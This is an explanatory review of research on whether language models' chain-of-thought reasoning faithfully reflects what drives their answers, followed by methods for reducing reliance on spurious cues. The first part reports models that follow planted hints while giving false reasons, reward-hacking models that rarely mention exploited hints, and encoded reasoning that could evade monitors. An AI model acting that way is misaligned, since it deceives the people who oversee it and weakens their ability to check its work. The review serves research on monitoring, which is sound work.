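A model's written reasoning can affect its answer because the model calculates the answer from both the question and that reasoning. But the question can also influence the answer directly, without leaving any trace in the reasoning. So we need to test both whether the answer depends on the reasoning and whether the reasoning leaves out something that influenced the answer.

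In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answers depend on its written reasoning by changing that reasoning. They used an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once. On algebra problems, the model's answer with full reasoning differed from its answer with no reasoning more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, the two answers differed less than 10% of the time.

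The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's written steps. In one problem, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four. The model correctly calculated 7.2%. The researchers then changed the figure in the second step to 20%, and the model continued from there, calculated 6%, and chose 4.67% from a list that did not include 6%. In this case the answer depended on the written steps.

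Two further tests checked whether the model used the text in hidden ways. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave the model the same extra room for calculation but did not improve its accuracy. When another model reworded the reasoning, accuracy stayed almost the same, so the benefit probably did not come from information hidden in the exact wording. These results come from one older model whose chains of thought were usually only three to six sentences long.

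Lanham and colleagues found that reasoning changed the answers of a smaller model, with 13 billion parameters, more often than those of the large model on seven of the eight sets. They conclude that larger models reason less faithfully on most of these tasks. But a large model may be able to answer an easy question without written reasoning. The reasoning it writes could still accurately describe why the answer is right, and Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning produced after a conclusion is settled can be faithful.

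*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) later applied a similar idea to individual reasoning steps. It corrupts a step, removes everything after it, and examines the model's internal states as well as its answer. It locates a "reasoning horizon" 70% to 85% of the way through the text, after which further reasoning has less and less influence on the answer.

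### The hint test

Researchers usually look for unmentioned influences by adding a known one to the prompt. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then ask the same question with a cue that points to a different option, such as a professor's opinion. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the cue.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, describe a question about a culture once known as the temple-mound builders. The model QwQ-32B-Preview correctly chose "Mississippian", but switched to "Hohokam" when the prompt added that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. In one response, the reasoning was that Mississippian seemed the best fit but that the model should respect the professor's choice. Another response simply claimed that the Hohokam were associated with temple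 mounds.

The result of the test is a proportion:

$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{answers that moved to the cue, with reasoning that mentions it}}{\text{answers that moved to the cue}}.$$

Suppose researchers ask 200 questions and the cue changes 60 answers. If the reasoning mentions the cue in 24 of those 60 cases, the rate is $24/60 = 40\%$. The other 140 answers do not count because the cue had no visible effect on them.

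Some answers may also change by chance. If 4 of the 60 would have changed to the same option without the cue, and none of those 4 mentioned it, the corrected rate is $24/56 \approx 43\%$. Chua and Evans found that answers changed about 1% to 5% of the time for reasons other than the cue, so they used cues with a larger effect.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They either suggested an answer to GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 or showed them worked examples in which the right option was always (A). The models' answers shifted towards the suggested option or (A), but their explanations gave other reasons. A forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, points out that this rules out the question affecting the answer only through the written reasoning.

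Those models wrote out their reasoning when asked to. Newer "reasoning models" receive extra training in solving problems this way, often with rewards for correct final answers. Chua and Evans found that this training improved results on the hint test. DeepSeek-R1 described the professor's influence in 59% of the answers that changed, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but lacks the reasoning training.

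The improvement depended heavily on the cue. When a black square marked the right answer in a series of examples and then a possibly wrong option in the final question, DeepSeek-R1 described the square's influence 25% of the time. When a user disagreed with an answer and asked whether the model was sure, the rate was close to zero for every model. Chua and Evans required the reasoning to present the cue as a cause, so merely repeating the professor's opinion did not count.

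Chua and Evans suggest that reward models may have discouraged older models from mentioning cues. They tested this by having GPT-4o score pairs of responses to the same question, and the response that left out the cue usually scored higher. For example, a response that argues confidently for "Hohokam" reads better than one that favors "Mississippian" and then defers to a professor. This is only indirect evidence, because Chua and Evans did not have the reward models that the companies had used.

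*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested six kinds of hint and reported lower rates. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Training with rewards for correct answers raised these rates a little before they levelled off. When reward training instead taught models to exploit hints, as with the flawed answer checkers, they mentioned the hints in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

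### Twelve open-weight models

These studies tested only a few models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions from two academic knowledge benchmarks, using hints that each pointed to a wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a professor, and another claimed that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Others put the answer in a data tag, described it as what the automatic grader expected, or said that it came from unauthorized access to the answer key. A sixth hint only reordered the options, so Young left it out of the main comparison.

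The text hints changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the judge, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. Young concludes that training matters more than size, but the models differed in many ways and the study did not vary training separately.

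Young's companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), reclassified the same 10,276 cases. One method searched the reasoning for set phrases such as "the professor suggested". A second method ran this search first, then had three language models vote on the remaining cases. The table compares the second method with Claude Sonnet 4.

| Hint | Answers moved | Phrase search and vote | Claude Sonnet 4 |
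|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Answer in a data tag | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grader's expected answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unauthorized answer key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All | 10,276 | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The choice of judge changes both the conclusion and the ranking of the models. By Claude Sonnet 4's count, models acknowledged the professor less often than an unauthorized answer key, but by the combined method they acknowledged the professor most often of all. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by the combined method and seventh by Claude Sonnet 4's count, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

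Phrase search alone gave 74.4% overall. However, Young's figures for each of the five hints imply an average of about 82% for that method, so at least one set of numbers must be wrong.

Most of the disagreement comes from what counts as acknowledgement. Suppose the reasoning notes that a professor suggested B, then analyses the chemistry and also reaches B. A phrase search counts this as acknowledgement because the text mentions the professor. Claude Sonnet 4 was asked to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint, and it rejected such cases because the text presents the answer as the result of independent analysis. This is probably misleading, since the answer was different without the hint, but a reader would still learn that the professor's opinion was in the prompt.

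Both counts are useful. The count of mentions shows how often the text could alert someone to the hint, and the count of stated dependence shows how often the text gives the hint as a reason. Neither measures the model's computation directly, and Young had no human labels to check the classifiers against.

This is also why averaging results across studies would be meaningless. For DeepSeek-R1, Chen and colleagues reported 39%, Chua and Evans 59% for a single cue, and Young either 74.8% or 94.8% depending on the classifier. Young's hints were more explicit than those of Chen and colleagues, and the version of the model may have changed, so these four figures do not form a trend.

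### Helpful and harmful hints

In *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Cornish and Rogers (2025) gave the model 445 puzzles about the order of objects. Each prompt ended with a "dev note" saying that the correct answer was (A). They counted every response, including those in which the answer stayed the same, and found one of the largest contrasts: DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the note in 94.6% of the 299 cases where the note was wrong, but in only 2 of the 146 cases (1.4%) where the note was right.

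"Harmful" here means only that a hint pointed to the wrong answer. Such a hint conflicts with the model's own solution, which gives the model something to discuss in its reasoning. A correct hint agrees with that solution and may have had no effect on the answer. The model solved all but one of the puzzles without hints, so helpful hints could hardly improve its answers.

Cornish and Rogers did find indirect evidence that the correct notes had an effect, even though the reasoning almost never mentioned them. They counted how often the reasoning included a further check, such as trying another order. For puzzles whose answer was (A), this happened 62.3% of the time without a note and 45.2% of the time with a note confirming the answer, which suggests that the correct note reduced checking. With a misleading note, the reasoning included a further check 99.7% of the time.

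The standard hint test, by contrast, would have made DeepSeek-R1 look almost perfectly transparent. The misleading note changed a correct answer to (A) in only 31 cases, and the reasoning mentioned the note in 30 of them.

In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, Meek, Sprejer and colleagues (2025) report that models kept their correct answer in 67% to 76% of cases despite a misleading cue. Many models did not mention the cue in these cases either, but that omission is harder to interpret because a model that disregards a cue may have nothing important to report about it.

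### The reasoning and the final answer

Reasoning models produce a long chain of thought, which a product may hide, and a final response for the user. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched both texts for keywords related to the hint, again using the responses from the 12 models. Among 10,506 answers that followed a misleading hint, 55.4% had these keywords only in the reasoning and 32.4% had them in both texts. Only 0.5% had them in the final response alone, and 11.8% had them in neither.

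People who see only the final response will therefore miss many references to hints. But the models conceal less than these figures suggest. In most cases from the models with the largest gaps, the final response was just a letter such as "C". The prompt had asked for exactly one answer, so it was reasonable to give a letter without an explanation.

The keywords also included common words such as "source", "consistent" and "evaluation". A chain of thought thousands of words long could easily contain one of these without referring to the hint. Such false matches probably inflate the count for the longer text, although Young calls keyword matching conservative because it misses paraphrases.

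Individual examples give stronger evidence that a response can misrepresent the reasoning before it. On a question about diabetes and urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought supported option B because high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth. Its final response followed the hint and chose option D, arguing that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer mineral deposits on a catheter. That argument appeared nowhere in the chain of thought. Young chose such cases from a review of more than 60, so they show that the behaviour occurs but not how common it is.

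### Leaving something out and giving a false reason

An explanation can omit a cause without being false. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the hint test treats every failure to mention a hint as unfaithfulness. This assumes that a step-by-step explanation could include all of a network's computation. Any readable explanation has to leave most of it out, just as a person's explanation of a decision leaves out nearly everything that happened in the brain.

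The objection is right about omission in general, but it is weaker when the omitted hint decided the answer. Someone who reads that the Hohokam were associated with temple mounds will think this is why the model chose them, and will not discover that removing the mention of the professor would change the answer. The model has also given a false reason. Reasoning that gives a sound argument but omits a hint that pointed to the same answer is much less misleading.

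Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without artificially planted hints. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. The models sometimes answered "yes" to both and wrote a superficially coherent argument each time. A tendency to answer "yes" could explain both answers, but neither argument mentions it. The contradiction is visible only to someone who asks both questions.

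The hint test may also become less useful as models change. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes Anthropic as reporting that Claude Opus 4 used clues in the prompt much less often than earlier models, and in some settings hardly at all. If a hint changes only a few answers, a rate based on those answers is imprecise. The post argues that such tests still mostly work, and Young's hints still changed 20% to 45% of answers in the open-weight models.

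### When the reasoning is necessary

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, replied to the research on unfaithfulness in August 2025 with *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*. METR accepts that nobody should take everything in a chain of thought at face value. But it argues that people who monitor models need to know whether the text contains enough information to reveal particular behaviour, which does not require a complete account of every influence. It suggests treating the text as a scratchpad that helps a model plan and remember intermediate results.

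On this view, the usual hint test looks at the cases where the chain of thought matters least, because a model can follow "the answer is A" without writing anything down. METR also tested clues that a model could use only by working through them in text. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), the chain of thought in those cases almost always contained enough information for an automatic monitor to tell that the model was using the clue.

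The finding fits the earlier algebra experiments. If a model needs intermediate steps to solve a problem, those steps have to appear somewhere, and removing them changes the answer. But they could appear in a form that people cannot read. Young cites an experiment by Roger and Greenblatt that showed models can encode reasoning in ordinary-looking text, so METR's result may not hold for a model whose training rewards hiding its reasoning.

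METR's result is also less reassuring about surface cues than about elaborate plans. A model can favour "contradiction" when it reads "not", or choose a search tool when it sees a familiar tag, without writing out any reasoning. Chains of thought are therefore likely to be more informative about long calculations than about the quick associations behind many shortcuts. If the reasoning doesn't mention a cue, a reader still has to change the cue to learn whether it affected the answer.

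## Training models to stop relying on surface cues

Training data do not show which correlations will hold in new data, so a method for reducing reliance on surface cues needs that information from another source. Jiang and colleagues group the many published methods by whether they act on the data, during training or after it. Developers choosing among them also have to consider what information each one requires. The most demanding methods need a label for the cue on every training example. Others need labels on only a few hundred examples, or a person who can mark the irrelevant parts of an input.

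### Known groups

A common test for such repairs is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of oceans, lakes and forests. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, appear on water, and 95% of landbirds appear on land. In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. The accuracies in the table come from *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) and are for a network trained in the ordinary way.

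| Group | Training pictures | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 99.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 72.6% |

Weighted by the training proportions, the average is 97.3%, because the two groups with unusual backgrounds make up only 5% of the pictures.

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) trains on the worst group's loss instead of the average. With $L_g(\theta)$ for the average loss in group $g$ of a network with weights $\theta$, the objective is

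$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta).$$

The simplest procedure, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) outlines, trains at each step only on the group with the highest loss. Sagawa and colleagues found that a gradual version is more stable. It gives each group a weight $q_g$ and updates the weights by

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta L_h}},$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. Suppose two groups have losses of 0.1 and 2.0, equal starting weights of 0.5, and a step size of 1. The numerators are $0.5e^{0.1} \approx 0.55$ and $0.5e^{2} \approx 3.69$, and dividing by their sum gives weights of 0.13 and 0.87. The network then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. If the second group made up 5% of the data, ordinary training would have given it a weight of 0.05.

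With default settings, Group DRO often achieved little. A large network can memorize its training set, so the loss in every group falls to nearly zero and there is no worst group left to emphasize. On the celebrity portraits, where the task was to recognize blond hair, Group DRO and ordinary training both fitted the training pictures almost perfectly, but both classified only 41.1% of the worst group correctly in the test.

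Sagawa and colleagues therefore used strong regularization, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data. They either raised the penalty on large weights, by a factor of 10,000 for Waterbirds, or stopped training after one pass through the pictures. The table shows average and worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Setting | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 97.3% / 60.0% | 97.4% / 76.9% |
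| Strong penalty on weights | 95.7% / 21.3% | 96.6% / 84.6% |
| One pass through the data | 93.8% / 6.7% | 93.2% / 86.0% |
| Best settings for each method | 97.0% / 63.7% | 93.5% / 91.4% |

Regularization made ordinary training worse for the rare groups. A network that cannot fit every example lowers its average loss most by fitting the common ones. With the strong penalty, the ordinarily trained network got only 35.7% of the worst group's training pictures right, compared with 97.5% for the network trained with group DRO. Small groups are easier to memorize, so the researchers improved results further by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

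With the best settings, Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group by nearly 28 points and lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points. Whether the model is less accurate in practice depends on how common each group is where people use it. If all four groups were equally common, the ordinary network in the first table would average 85.4%, while a network with 91.4% accuracy on its worst group would average at least 91.4%.

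A simpler fix is to sample every group equally often. This reached 88.0% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds, so most of the gain there does not depend on Group DRO's changing weights. On MultiNLI, with groups defined by the label and the presence of a negation word, equal sampling had a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training, while Group DRO reached 77.7%.

Imperfect groups can still help. For the portraits, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a label for whether the person wore lipstick, and added four distracting attributes such as eyeglasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the gender labels and 37.8% for ordinary training with the same strong penalty. But lipstick is a close substitute for gender in these pictures, so the result doesn't show that a developer who missed the cue altogether would get a similar benefit.

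Group DRO can also put too much weight on a group whose loss stays high, for instance because its examples are inherently hard. *CTC-DRO* (2025), which addresses differences between languages in speech recognition, replaces $L_g$ in the exponent with $L_g/(q_g + \alpha)$, so that a group with a large weight gains weight more slowly. If two groups' losses stayed at 1 and 2, Group DRO would eventually give the second group almost all the weight. With a small $\alpha$ and small steps, the modified rule would settle near weights of one third and two thirds, where both groups have the same ratio of loss to weight. *STaR-DRO* (2026) instead divides each group's loss by the current average, so that the large losses of early training do not dominate later updates.

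### Unknown groups

Group labels are expensive to collect. For the toxic comments, someone would have to record every demographic group each comment mentions. Just Train Twice (JTT) uses a first network's mistakes as a substitute for these labels.

The method trains a network in the ordinary way for a limited time and collects the training examples that the network still misclassifies. It then trains a second network on the same data, with each of those examples repeated many times. On Waterbirds, the first network misclassified 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. This group made up 19% of the mistakes but only 1.2% of the training pictures.

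Liu and colleagues tested why JTT works by replacing each misclassified picture with a random one from the same group. Worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%, so the benefit comes almost entirely from the mix of groups rather than the particular pictures. When they removed waterbirds on water from the collected mistakes, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%. Waterbirds on water follow the usual correlation, but waterbirds are the rarer class, so JTT helps partly by balancing the classes.

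The next table gives average and worst-group accuracy on four tasks.

| Task (cue) | Ordinary training | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% / 72.6% | 93.3% / 86.7% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| Blond hair (gender) | 95.6% / 47.2% | 88.0% / 81.1% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI (negation) | 82.4% / 67.9% | 78.6% / 72.6% | 81.4% / 77.7% |
| Toxic comments (groups mentioned) | 92.6% / 57.4% | 91.1% / 69.3% | 88.9% / 69.9% |

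Liu and colleagues report that JTT closes an average of 75% of the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO, ranging from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on the toxic comments. The 95% figure is less impressive than it looks, because balancing toxic and non-toxic comments did about as well as Group DRO. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) describes similar suggestions from earlier work to discard examples from large classes, or sample the classes equally, and then train as usual, neither of which needs group labels.

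JTT trains without group labels but still needs some to choose its settings. The developer has to decide how long to train the first network and how many times to repeat the examples it gets wrong. Liu and colleagues chose these settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, a separate set of group-labelled examples for comparing settings. When they chose by average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on the portraits. Worst-group accuracy also fell for two rival methods that train without group labels.

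The validation set can be small. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled pictures were enough, although halving that number lowered worst-group accuracy to 76.0%. Labelling the pictures is easier than knowing what to label. Somebody must already suspect that the model relies on the background, and nobody had such a suspicion about the horse tags or the hospital markers.

### Several environments

A developer may not know the surface cue but still know where each example came from. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in the paper with the cows and camels example, uses this information to divide the training data into environments, such as different hospitals. It then looks for features that relate to the label in the same way in all of them.

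The ideal version requires a single final classifier to be the best possible one in every environment at once, which is hard to compute. The practical version, IRMv1, adds a penalty. With $L_e(f)$ for the loss of model $f$ in environment $e$, it minimizes

$$\sum_e \left[ L_e(f) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} L_e(w f)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right].$$

The number $w$ multiplies all the model's scores. If the derivative is not zero, larger or smaller scores would fit that environment better, so the model is underconfident or overconfident there.

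The coloured digits from the section on training illustrate this, with the two halves of the training data as environments. A rule that predicts from colour with 85% confidence, the pooled rate, is overconfident in the half where colour is right 80% of the time and underconfident in the half where it is right 90% of the time. Its derivatives are about 0.087 and −0.087. A rule that predicts from shape with 75% confidence has a derivative of zero in each half, because shape is right 75% of the time in both. The colour rule has the lower average loss, 0.42 against 0.56, but adding the penalty gives the shape rule the lower total when $\lambda$ is above about 19. In the test data, which *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) also uses, colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time, so the colour rule would be right for 10% of the digits and the shape rule for 75%.

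IRM can remove a cue only if the strength of its correlation differs between environments. If 95% of cows stood on grass in every country, a classifier based on grass would have the right confidence everywhere and would incur no penalty. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) also found that IRMv1 failed on the coloured digits, most clearly when the roles were swapped so that colour was the stable feature.

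*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed of seven datasets that each contain data from several sources, and used it to compare nine algorithms, including IRM and Group DRO, under the same experimental conditions. Carefully tuned ordinary training matched the best results on all seven datasets. The paper argues that a method for new conditions is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings, since a developer has no data from those conditions to choose with. JTT's results on Waterbirds illustrate this, because they were good or bad depending on the criterion for choosing its settings.

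DomainBed does not refute Group DRO's results on Waterbirds because it tests a different problem. In the Waterbirds experiments, the researchers knew the cue, labelled it and measured performance on the group it harmed. DomainBed tests whether a model works on data from a source it has never encountered, which may differ from the training data in many ways at once.

### Retraining the last layer

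All these methods change how the whole network is trained. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, asked whether that is necessary. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds that differed in the share of birds shown on their usual background, and tested each network on ordinary test pictures and on the same birds against plain grey.

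| Training birds on their usual background | Worst group, ordinary test | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The network in the last row was trained without any pictures of waterbirds on land. It misclassified most pictures in its worst group, but with the background removed it recognized birds almost as well as a network trained on balanced data. So it had learned what the birds look like but gave that information too little weight.

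The final layer adds up weighted evidence, so changing its weights can be enough to correct the model. Suppose the "waterbird" score is twice the evidence from the bird plus three times the evidence from the background. For a waterbird on land, the bird contributes $+2$ and the background $-3$, so the total is $-1$ and the model predicts "landbird". Kirichenko and colleagues keep the earlier layers and refit only the final one, using a small set of pictures in which the four combinations of bird and background are equally common. The background no longer predicts the label in that set, so its weight shrinks and the same bird gets a score near $+2$.

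"Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations" reports that refitting only a network's last layer matches or beats more complicated methods on standard tests. On large ImageNet networks, refitting takes only minutes and reduces reliance on backgrounds and texture. The pictures used for refitting should be new. Reusing training pictures worked significantly less well, perhaps because the network had memorized some of them.

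The networks in the Waterbirds experiments had first learned from ImageNet, which contains many birds, so they may have already learned the core feature there. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a second image. When the digit always predicted the label, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. Even so, a new final layer could recover much of the information about the second image when it showed another digit or a piece of clothing. This method worked less well for cars and trucks, which are harder to learn. When the digit predicted the label 99% or 95% of the time, recovery was nearly complete for all three kinds of image.

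This agrees with Tsoy and Konstantinov's finding that the final layer accounts for most of the loss of the core feature, and with the improvement that the same repair produced in the skin-cancer network. But refitting cannot restore a feature that the earlier layers never extracted. Like Group DRO, the method also balances only the groups that someone has defined.

### Rewriting the examples

A developer can instead change the data so that the cue stops predicting the label. Stylized-ImageNet did this for texture by repainting photographs. In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked online workers to edit film reviews just enough to reverse the verdict. A worker might change "a gripping thriller with Tom Hanks" to "a tedious thriller with Tom Hanks". "Thriller" and "Tom Hanks" then appear once with each label,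 so they don't help predict the label within the pair.

Classifiers trained only on the original reviews did badly on the edited ones, and vice versa. Classifiers trained on both sets did well on both. But this test is limited, because the edited test reviews were produced in the same way as the edited training reviews.

Later tests on other data were less favourable. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) compared training sets of equal size. This controlled for the extra examples that editing produces.

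Joshi and He (2022) offer an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Anything the worker leaves unchanged within a pair loses its link to the label, whether it is a surface cue or a core feature. If workers usually reverse a verdict by changing an adjective, a model is less likely to learn from a sentence such as "I left after twenty minutes". And if they often create a contradiction by inserting "not", the edited data strengthen the link between "not" and contradiction, which the method was supposed to remove. The method therefore depends on varied edits, but quick edits by paid workers tend to be repetitive.

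### Training on explanations

Heat maps and similar tools can show that a model relies on a source tag, and some methods feed that finding back into training. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, have a person mark the irrelevant parts of each input. With $A_i = 1$ for a marked pixel $i$ and 0 for any other, and $p_k$ for the probability the model gives to class $k$, they add the penalty

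$$\lambda \sum_i \left( A_i\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_i} \sum_k \log p_k \right)^2$$

to the usual loss. The penalty is large when a small change in a marked pixel would change the model's probabilities. In the two-feature example from the section on training, marking the surface feature $x_s$ would put its weight $w_s$ into the derivative as a factor, so training would push $w_s$ towards zero.

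The method needs no balanced data, so it is useful when every training picture of a disease carries the same hospital's marker. But someone has to label the pixels the network should ignore, which is impossible when texture and shape occupy the same pixels. The penalty also restricts only the network's response to small changes in the labeled region, so the network could still respond if the whole region were removed. SHIFT avoids the problem of shared pixels by deleting internal features that a person judges irrelevant, but it needs features that people can interpret.

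Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, automate the choice of which image regions to alter. For a picture of a goose, their method first picks a similar class with a high score, such as "coot". It divides the picture into regions and searches for the ones whose removal most favours "coot" over "goose". It then fills those regions with a mixture of blurred, simplified and average colour. If the network still classifies the altered picture as a goose, but by a smaller margin, the method adds the picture to the training data with the label "goose". For example, if the scores for goose and coot go from 8 and 5 to 6 and 5.5, the margin falls from 3 to 0.5 and the picture is added.

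One test used CLIP, a large pretrained model, with its image encoder frozen and only a final classifier trained on top. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 71.4% to 77.1%. On artistic versions of the same kinds of object, such as paintings and cartoons, it rose from 31.6% to 49.7%, and on sketches from 33.9% to 38.0%. ResNet-101, a CNN retrained in full, gained much less. Its accuracy on ImageNet stayed at about 79%, and its accuracy on the artistic versions rose from 36.8% to 38.4%. Training took about 1.5 times as long as usual.

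The choice of regions explains little of the large CLIP gain. The counterfactual search without the special filling raised accuracy on the artistic versions only to 34.8%, so the filling accounts for 15 of the 18 points. Using the same filling in random regions would show how much the search contributes. The learning rate was also only one millionth, so the ordinary classifier may not have finished learning.

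This method may not repair shortcuts, for a more basic reason. Chen and colleagues want a network to use more of the available evidence, so that it still recognizes a swan when the head is hidden. Their method hides whatever the network relies on most, whether that is a source tag or the swan's neck. If it hides the neck, the remaining evidence includes both the wings and the lake, so a network could pass these tests while depending on the background more than before.

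### Gradients that point the wrong way

For language models, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, look for training examples that teach a shortcut, even when their labels are correct. They compare the gradient $g_s$ from each example with the gradient $g_V$ from a validation set that the shortcut cannot solve:

$$A(s) = \frac{g_s \cdot g_V}{\|g_s\|\,\|g_V\|}.$$

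A value near 1 means that learning from the example would also reduce the validation loss, and a negative value means that it would increase it. A second measure, $R(s)$, is the share of the gradient that comes from the words of the final answer instead of the reasoning before it. The score combines the two,

$$S(s) = \max(0,\ 0.3 - A(s)) + \max(0,\ R(s) - 0.5),$$

and each example gets a weight of $e^{-3S(s)}$. An example with $A = -0.1$ and $R = 0.8$ has a score of 0.7 and a weight of about 0.12.

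The method also edits the gradients of suspicious examples. When the alignment $A$ is below 0.3, it removes the part of the example's gradient $g_s$ that lies along $g_V$. If $g_V$ is $(1, 0)$ and $g_s$ is $(-0.5, 1)$, this removes the harmful part and leaves $(0, 1)$. But if $g_s$ is $(0.2, 1)$, with an alignment of about 0.2, the same step removes the only part that would have helped. Cao and colleagues say the removed part does not transfer to real reasoning, but this is true only when the alignment is negative.

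They tested the method on three artificial tasks. In one, the model must decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut is to check whether the first is at least 5. The shortcut rule determined 70% of the training labels. The table shows averages over the three tasks.

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy where the shortcut is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.8% | 19.4% |
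| JTT | 67.9% | 19.0% |
| IRM | 73.3% | 34.4% |
| Group DRO | 73.5% | 36.0% |
| Removing examples the model finds easy | 74.7% | 54.6% |
| Gradient-aware training | 92.5% | 87.9% |

Cao and colleagues claim a 40-point lead in the last column, but that is over a baseline that scored 47.7%. Their lead over the best rival is 33 points. Their search over settings also lists 87.6% and 74.2% for what appear to be the same settings as in the main result, and they do not explain the difference.

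The model had 3.2 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in current language models, and its tasks involved a few numbers instead of ordinary language. The method doesn't need group labels, but it does need 500 validation examples that follow only the true rule, and a developer who can collect those already knows a good deal about the shortcut. Last-layer retraining would be a natural alternative, since it uses the same kind of data and needs much less computation.

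### When one shortcut replaces another

Most of these tests involve one known cue. A good result shows that the model depends less on that cue, but not what it uses instead. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, named after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

The UrbanCars dataset asks networks to tell city cars from country cars using images with two surface cues, the background and a nearby object. City cars usually appear on a street beside an object such as a traffic light, and country cars usually appear on a rural road beside something like a cow. When a method corrected only for the background, networks often came to rely more on the object, and correcting only for the object often made them rely more on the background.

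Gradient starvation may explain why a model that relies less on the background can come to rely more on the traffic light. When the backgrounds are balanced, they no longer predict the label, so the training error rises. The model can reduce that error more easily by using the traffic light than by learning the shape of the car. Group DRO with groups defined by label and background does not prevent this, because the traffic light still predicts the label well within each group. BERT may have similarly replaced one surface cue with another after its extra training on HANS-like sentences.

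The second test, ImageNet-W, uses a previously unnoticed cue in ImageNet, where many photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. When Li, Evtimov and colleagues added a similar watermark to pictures of other things, accuracy fell across a wide range of networks, even large ones pretrained on far more data.

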